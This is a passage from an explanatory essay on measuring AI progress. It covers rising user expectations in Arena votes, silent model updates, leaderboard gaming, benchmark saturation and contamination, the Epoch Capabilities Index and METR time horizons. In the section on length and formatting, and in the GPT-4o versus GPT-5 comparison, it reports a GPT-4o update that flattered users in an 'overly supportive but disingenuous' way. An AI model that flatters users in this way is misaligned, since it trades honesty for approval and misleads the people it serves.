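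A third possibility is that as bad answers become rarer, people start to call milder faults "bad". *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small effect of this kind in participants who, when they saw fewer clear symptoms, began to count milder ones as illness. But rarity can have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, notes that observers are typically more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare.

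The data also don't prove that better AI caused the harsher verdicts. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line with time, so anything else that grew over the same months, such as press coverage of chatbots' mistakes, could explain the verdicts equally well. Arena's voters chose to spend time comparing AI models, so their expectations may have risen faster than other people's.

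The votes end in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on later votes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, lists as future work a study that would follow the same users for 6 to 12 months and compare their satisfaction with Arena's ratings. It is therefore unknown whether expectations have kept rising.

### When the product really did change

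Users who complain that a model has got worse are sometimes right. The best-known early evidence came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, which OpenAI had offered under the same product name. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 answered correctly 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, even when prompted to, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

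Many readers of a study comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4 concluded that the model had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed this. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics added 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither was doing the calculation.

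The 84% comes from a revised version of the study, which added 500 non-primes. This does not fully answer the criticism, because the added numbers were drawn at random, and about four-fifths of such non-primes are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The critics had left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that checked for small factors such as 2, 3 and 5 and otherwise guessed "prime" would score about 90% on the revised test and fail the critics' test. The study shows a real change in behaviour, which could break a program that relied on the old answers, but it is weak evidence of a loss of capability.

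More recent changes went in both directions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots behave in long conversations with users who may be becoming delusional. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio for the model of the same name had reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but they got similar results for GPT-4o, so differences in method alone probably do not explain the reversal.

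Anthropic has twice confirmed that complaints about Claude had a real cause. Willison quotes its explanation that three infrastructure bugs "intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" in August and early September 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced later complaints to three changes in its products. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and later that month a bug made Claude discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April, Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short, which lowered the score on one test by 3%. It had fixed all three by 20 April.

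Anthropic says the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Outside researchers testing the models directly through Anthropic's API would probably have missed the problems too, because the changes made the product worse without affecting the API or the underlying models.

Outsiders often cannot tell which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers and found that only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name pointed to. The name deepseek-chat, for example, had been available continuously since May 2024, while DeepSeek replaced the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model the developer had evaluated for safety.

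### Correcting for the drift

Voters became harsher towards all the models at once, so an evaluator can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the verdicts on others. Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how much harsher voters were each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted these estimates from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.

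Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

The correction removes anything that affects all the models, such as harder prompts or a redesigned website, so its success does not prove that voters caused the drift. It would also hide a real decline that affected every reference model. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, since no host can alter them.

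Companies could use the same method in satisfaction surveys. Suppose users are dissatisfied with 20% of a chatbot's answers in two successive years, while their dissatisfaction with a set of saved answers from an old model rises from 25% to 33%. The company would know that its chatbot had improved enough to offset users' higher expectations. Without the saved answers, it might conclude that the year's work had achieved nothing. Companies could also ask users both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, which would separate relative judgments from absolute ones.

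Rising satisfaction is hard to interpret without such a reference. Chatterji and colleagues used an automatic classifier to infer ChatGPT users' satisfaction from their follow-up messages. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), satisfied reactions had become more common, and by mid-2025 they outnumbered dissatisfied ones by more than four to one. ChatGPT may have improved faster than expectations rose, or users may have learned what to ask it. The measure is also shaky, because people who rated the quality of a sample of conversations themselves hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.13).

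Correcting for rising expectations helps show whether a chatbot's answers have improved. A company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied should not make this correction. If people now need more from a chatbot, their dissatisfaction is real, and judging the answers by an old standard would hide it.

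## What can a leaderboard of human votes show about progress?

A ranking built from users' choices between two answers could track progress even as users become harder to please, because rising standards should not affect which answer they prefer. The best-known such ranking comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which turns millions of blind votes into one preference rating for each model.

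### How votes become ratings

Arena uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has the same form as the exam formula, with a rival model in place of the task:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

The ratings are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model.

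| Rating gap | Expected share of votes for the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model would leave its predictions unchanged. To anchor the scale, Arena gave Mixtral 8x7B, an old open-weight model, a rating of 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A rating of 1,500 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a model can lead the table even if voters consider its answers poor.

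Differences between models can still add up to show long-term progress. In a mid-November 2026 table that leaves out ties, Arena gave its leading model 1,550 points and the original GPT-4, from March 2023, 1,202 points. The 348-point gap implies that the newer model would win about 88% of votes between them. This can be estimated even if voters never compared the two directly, because votes on other models link them. But the calculation assumes that a model's strength is the same against every opponent and on every prompt. That is doubtful over three and a half years in which the prompts changed and Arena retired many older models.

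### Why the leading models are so close

The differences at the top are much smaller. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, another Gemini 4 model was second with 1,520, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. The leader would win only about 55% of votes against the fifteenth. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had just released, scored one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the leaderboard since February.

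Such small gaps could mean the models are nearly equal, or that most prompts are too easy to show the difference. Suppose a new model wins every vote on one prompt in ten, where it is clearly better, and voters choose at random on the rest. It will win 55% of votes and lead by 35 points. If only one prompt in twenty is hard enough to show the difference, the lead falls to 17 points, although neither model has changed. Getting even better at the hard prompts would not increase the lead, since the new model already wins all of those votes. Easy prompts can therefore create a ceiling effect even though ratings have no fixed maximum.

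Arena's data show this compression. In November 2025 it introduced a leaderboard restricted to expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the two sets of ratings as of 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1,465, so voters were almost evenly split. On expert prompts, Opus led 1,545 to 1,440, which implies it would beat Grok about 65% of the time. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported a similar pattern. Meta's small Llama-3-8B did about as well as an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall, but dropped sharply on the hard ones.

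Harder subjects don't always separate the leaders. On software and IT prompts, Arena's top two models were one point apart in November 2026, after three million votes. Narrow categories can also run short of votes. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leader on French prompts had only 179 votes, and its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

A near-tie on a benchmark, like one in human votes, is weak evidence that models are equal on other measures. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared published scores for 34 models. The top five on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were within 1.3 percentage points of one another, but their scores on a graduate-level science test were 9.1 points apart. Rankings can also differ between measures. OpenAI had no model in Arena's top fifteen in November, although one of its models was first on the Epoch Capabilities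 Index in September, according to Epoch AI's *Models* page.

The leaders are so close that first place can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched old Arena data for the most influential votes and found that removing just two of 57,477 would swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets lower a rating more than ordinary defeats because the formula assigns them a very low probability.

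The result shows that the top two models were practically tied. Two random mistakes would not necessarily change the winner, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most. Sports rankings can be just as sensitive. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team. The ranking was more robust on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing the leader there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Expert judging may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also had only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

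### Length, formatting and waiting time

When two answers are about equally good, presentation can decide the vote. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard in which people compare answers during ordinary chats. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also preferred answers that had richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought.

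Both companies correct for style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula. Scale AI's version is:

log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + γ₁ × extra length + γ₂ × extra formatting + γ₃ × extra loading time

The computer estimates the γs together with the models' strengths, so a model gets less credit for wins that the length or formatting of its answers would predict. The correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

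Correcting votes for answer length or loading time can also discount real quality. A longer answer may win because it contains something useful, and a slow model may have spent the time getting the answer right. When Scale AI corrected only for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh. The votes alone cannot show how much of that fall was a fair correction. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped on harder prompts, but its users seldom sent those.

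The formula also leaves out warmth and flattery, which are harder to measure than token counts. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. The company admitted that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

### GPT-4o against GPT-5

After users protested at the loss of GPT-4o, two blind tests compared it with GPT-5. In one, Surge AI had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with both models. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% a tie.

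GPT-4o won about 53% of the decisive choices. Surge AI calls this a "clear preference", but it is only roughly 1.5 standard errors from an even split and could easily be chance. Many evaluators judged more than one conversation, which makes the result even less certain. Surge AI paid for the study itself, but it sells human evaluations, so it benefits if they seem necessary.

The topics also gave more weight to personality than to problem-solving. Surge AI left out science and advanced reasoning, and evaluators vented, chatted or asked for sensitive advice. Evaluators flagged GPT-4o for flattery in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. When one evaluator complained of having no success at dating, GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5, but others wanted GPT-4o's warmth.

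An anonymous developer's public website produced the opposite result. Visitors chose between unlabelled answers over 5, 10 or 20 rounds, and a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o. The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, which may have removed some of what people liked about GPT-4o. VentureBeat also gives no overall count, and people who post their results may differ from those who don't.

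Arena has far more votes on these models, and its voters prefer the older one. In November 2026, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ranked 101st, ahead of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting (113th) and GPT-5 Chat (126th). The newer models do relatively better on expert prompts. In Arena's 2025 analysis, GPT-4o's rating was 18 points lower with experts than with general users, while the ratings of the GPT-5.x models and OpenAI's other recent reasoning models were 14 to 35 points higher.

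Tests with checkable answers show a much larger difference. According to VentureBeat, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on real-world coding tasks and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. On a mathematics competition, GPT-5 scored 94.6% and GPT-4o scored 71%. Both blind tests used GPT-5 Chat, which answers without extended reasoning, so they could not show what reasoning added. People who missed GPT-4o were probably reporting a real preference, but that preference is a poor guide to whether AI had become more capable.

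Personality is only one reason that the models people like may not be the most capable. Peter Gostev, who works at Arena, built a test of about 155 nonsensical questions, such as whether indentation style or the length of variable names does more to explain how often a team releases software. In Gostev (2026), *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, recent Claude models usually objected, but GPT and Gemini models accepted the nonsense about half the time. More reasoning sometimes made models more likely to accept it. Newer Gemini models now lead Arena's votes, but those votes don't show whether the models still accept nonsensical questions.

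### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

Companies can also learn to please Arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that some companies could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI also received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, which could help them train for its prompts. Arena had silently retired 205 models while officially listing only 47. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

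When a company tests many variants of a model and picks the best score, luck tends to make that score too high. In Arena's November 2026 table, a model with about 3,300 votes has a margin of error of 13 points. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with that many votes each, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. That is nearly the gap between first and third place in the main table.

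Singh and colleagues claimed a much larger effect, about 100 points from testing ten variants. Arena replied that the figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper also gives a figure of about 50 points from twenty variants, so neither is a dependable estimate. Arena put the boost at 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes arrived. It added that any company could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

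Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. The difference was within normal variation, but a company that can choose which score to publish can exploit that variation.

Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's ranking, but not the effect of tuning for voters' tastes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by Willison, said that the released version of Llama 4 had no such tuning and so ranked "further down". To test what such tuning could achieve, Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.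 Arena objected that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The experiment therefore does not show how much a model would gain with human voters, but it does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena's kind of prompt without becoming much better in general.

Arena has since changed several methods, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it gave less weight to models that appeared most often, which widened the margins of error. That September it began removing votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. It also began marking the score of any privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the model after its release. These changes reduce the role of luck, but they do not reveal how many variants a company tried. In its reply, Arena defended publishing results only for models the public can use.

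### The case for votes

Votes have some advantages over benchmarks. Voters are not told which model wrote each answer, so a brand or a disappointing launch should not sway them, although some can probably recognise a familiar style. They bring their own tasks, including jokes and letters, which have no marking scheme. New prompts arrive every day, so a company cannot simply train its model on the answers. People do reuse prompts, though, and Arena discards about 10% of votes for this reason.

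Votes also record what people want. If most people prefer a friendly answer to an equally correct cold one, friendliness is an improvement for them, and a company that ignored it would make a worse product. But the same votes are misleading when used to measure how well a model can do science or write secure code.

Arena's ratings only compare models with each other, but its "both are bad" button lets voters judge answers in absolute terms. Gostev counted how often voters rejected both answers when two of the top 25 models met. They did so in 17–20% of votes before reasoning models arrived, about 12% after o1's release, and about 9% by early 2026. On expert software prompts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less on prompts about medicine, finance and law.

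Until at least August 2024, voters were judging unchanged models more and more harshly, which would push the rate up. The rate fell anyway, which suggests that the best models have since improved faster than voters' standards rose, and that people noticed. The prompts and voters also changed over those years, so some of the fall may have other causes. The fall is still better evidence of what users perceive than petitions are, and it suggests that they could see improvement while commentators were saying that AI progress had stalled.

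## How can capability be measured after individual tests are used up?

Researchers need benchmarks with checkable answers to find out whether a model can repair software or solve a hard mathematics problem, because votes only show which answers people prefer. These benchmarks stop being useful over time, and one of the best-known coding benchmarks lasted about eighteen months.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

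SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed those that looked faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

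Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the bug report did not mention. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the report left out.

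About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If passing those 82 problems requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 81%, so the slowdown may have been due more to the test than to the models.

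Some models had prior information about the benchmark's problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled which release of the software introduced that parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of problems or their solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification code.

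Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen during training. It did not estimate how many points this added to their scores, so nobody can simply subtract the effect.

A score also depends on the software around the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models better tools and higher token limits on this benchmark. When it retested some models, their scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed. Comparing an old model's score from before the update with a new model's score from after it would therefore overstate AI progress.

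### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. If the scores are indistinguishable but far from that maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model could make it informative again.

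To measure this, they compared the best score with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the expected random error. Akhtar and colleagues counted values of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. To keep the largest from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, which treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. Suppose the best model scores 80% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 70%. The ordinary standard error is 2.7 points, so the gap is clearly real and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the standard error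 is 12.9 points and the index is 0.55, which counts as moderate saturation.

When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, but their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The study's index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

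Benchmarks tended to be more saturated if they were older or had fewer questions. The link with question count is partly built into the saturation formula, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private did not seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even a secret test would eventually become too easy.

### Linking an old model to a new one

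Researchers can replace a used-up benchmark with a harder one, but then they need a way to compare scores on the two. School examiners have the same problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, the branch of statistics that supplied the earlier formula for a model's chance of success on easy and hard tasks.

For benchmarks, the theory gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

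expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around the point where capability equals difficulty and the model scores 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range of capability.

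Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as a third model took both of theirs. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set in the style of a competition. These three models form a chain:

| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 54% | no score |
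| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no score | 87% |

Rearranging the formula gives logit(score) = α × (C − D), where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose for simplicity that the slope α is 1 on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini has a logit of 2.31 and Mistral 7B has 0.16. The difficulty D is the same for both models, so it cancels out when one logit is subtracted from the other, and GPT-4o mini is 2.15 units more capable. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-5 has a logit of 1.90 and GPT-4o mini has −2.59, a gap of 4.49. Adding the two gaps puts GPT-5 6.64 units above Mistral 7B.

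The same numbers predict the missing scores. GPT-5 should get 99.9% on GSM8K, and Mistral 7B about 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Neither test alone could have measured the full gap between the two models, because GPT-5 would be too close to the top of GSM8K and Mistral 7B too close to the bottom of OTIS Mock AIME.

With only one link, though, the measured distance depends heavily on which model is used. The original GPT-4 also took both tests, scoring 92% on the easier one and 1% on the harder one. Using it as the link instead of GPT-4o mini gives a distance of 8.78 units. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two models' scores on the harder test, 1% and 7%, which are two units apart as logits. When a score is near 0% or 100%, one lucky answer can change its logit a lot.

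One linking model is also not enough to estimate the slopes, because comparing them takes at least two models with scores on both tests. For example, if two models are one logit apart on GSM8K and two logits apart on OTIS Mock AIME, the second test is twice as steep. Researchers therefore use many models and tests, and estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. They also keep some anchor benchmarks that both older and newer models have taken, so that all the models can be placed on the same scale.

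### From the Rosetta Stone paper to the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The researchers used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's predictions as close as possible to the actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They did not include release dates or computing budgets, so the rise in capability they found over time was not an assumption of the method.

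The scores alone could not determine the scale. The predictions would stay the same if every capability and difficulty doubled while every slope halved, or if every capability and difficulty rose by 10. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Epoch AI, where three of the five researchers worked, turned the method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rescaled the scores for convenience, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

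Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and for known errors in the tests. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so Epoch AI converts a score of 25% to 0 and a score of 70% to 60%. An early version of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as full marks on those tiers. If it has tested a model at several reasoning settings, it uses the best score on each benchmark. The index therefore estimates what a well-configured model can do, which may be more than most users see.

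The current version also has a better measure of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues set each model's error bar by moving its estimated capability up and down until the formula's overall error grew by 5%. Those bars show which estimates are less certain, but not how likely the true value is to fall within them. Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. In Epoch AI's figures on leading reasoning models, o3 has an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. o3 is probably more capable, but the intervals overlap, so this isn't certain. Epoch AI fixed the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two have no intervals, and every other model's uncertainty is relative to them.

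A model's estimated score can change even when the model itself does not. An earlier version of the index, with 147 models, gave o3 about 144 points. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, and o3's score has since risen enough to halve the gap between them, from about six points to three. New benchmark results explain some of this rise, and changes in Epoch AI's method may explain the rest.

### What comes from the data and what from convention

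The values 130 and 150 are pure convention, and Epoch AI says that a single ECI value means nothing by itself. Comparisons between gaps do depend on the scores. In the earlier version, Mistral 7B had 112 points, GPT-4o mini had 126 and GPT-5 had 150. The second gap is therefore 1.7 times the first, and it would still be 1.7 times the first if Epoch AI had chosen 0 and 1 instead of 130 and 150. (With two tests and equal slopes, the chain above gave a ratio of 2.1.)

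That ratio also depends on modelling choices that the data do not settle, such as the shape of the curve. Someone could stretch the upper end of the scale, bend all the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Whether a ten-point gain means the same everywhere on such a scale is an old question about IQ tests, and Gregory Lewis raises it for the ECI in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026).

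Another choice is to describe each model with one number. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula of Ho and colleagues explained 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. One number can't show such specialisation. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes every model by four abilities. However, each extra ability has to be estimated from the same limited set of scores.

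The results also depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. If most available tests cover mathematics and code, a measure of "general capability" will mostly reflect ability in those two areas.

### METR's time horizon

A capability scale would be easier to understand if its unit meant something outside AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using human working time as the unit. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR maintains the time-horizon estimates.

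METR first times people on tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that computers can score automatically. The people it hires have about five years' experience on average and receive the same instructions as the AI. METR sets each task's length at the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of current tasks, it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

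Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log-odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because the equation uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the right side by the same amount as going from ten to twenty.

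In March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was h = 12 hours, with β at about 0.6. The curve gives the model a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task and 80% on a task of about 70 minutes. The chance would fall to 30% at 48 hours, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The data therefore cover the left side of the curve well but miss most of the right side.

People often misread these figures. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the model works, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results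 on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

### How much the estimates move

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the change raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake. A penalty on steep curves had made all the curves too shallow, which stretched those of recent models to the right and inflated their horizons. The correction reduced some of these horizons by up to 20%.

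METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much other reasonable choices would matter for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| One value of β shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
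| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

As the 9-hour figure shows, this method has the odd property that giving the model a better record on short tasks lowers its horizon. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

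Leaving out the public tasks makes a big difference because Opus 4.6 did very well on the five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. The correction for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

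All these figures lie within METR's margin of error, which Understanding AI reports as 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy the estimate is.

### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve that could bend but never turn downwards, and used the same curve for every AI model.

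The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the omitted families. Their two new methods beat a version of METR's method on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding is a reason to be careful with the early part of METR's chart but has little effect on estimates for recent models.

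One of the new methods also estimates each AI model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons do. So METR's horizons may be a good measure of ability on its tasks even where they are a poor measure of time.

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that the tasks represent real work, that one number per model is enough and that METR measured human time well. Their results cannot support those assumptions. They also point out that the time a task takes humans predicts AI success better in some fields than in others. METR found only a weak relationship when it tried the method on questions about videos, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of office tasks. A time horizon makes little sense where long tasks are not harder for AI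 than short ones.

### Running out of long tasks

Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but to measure them METR needs tasks that the best models often fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR warned on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart ended with that model.

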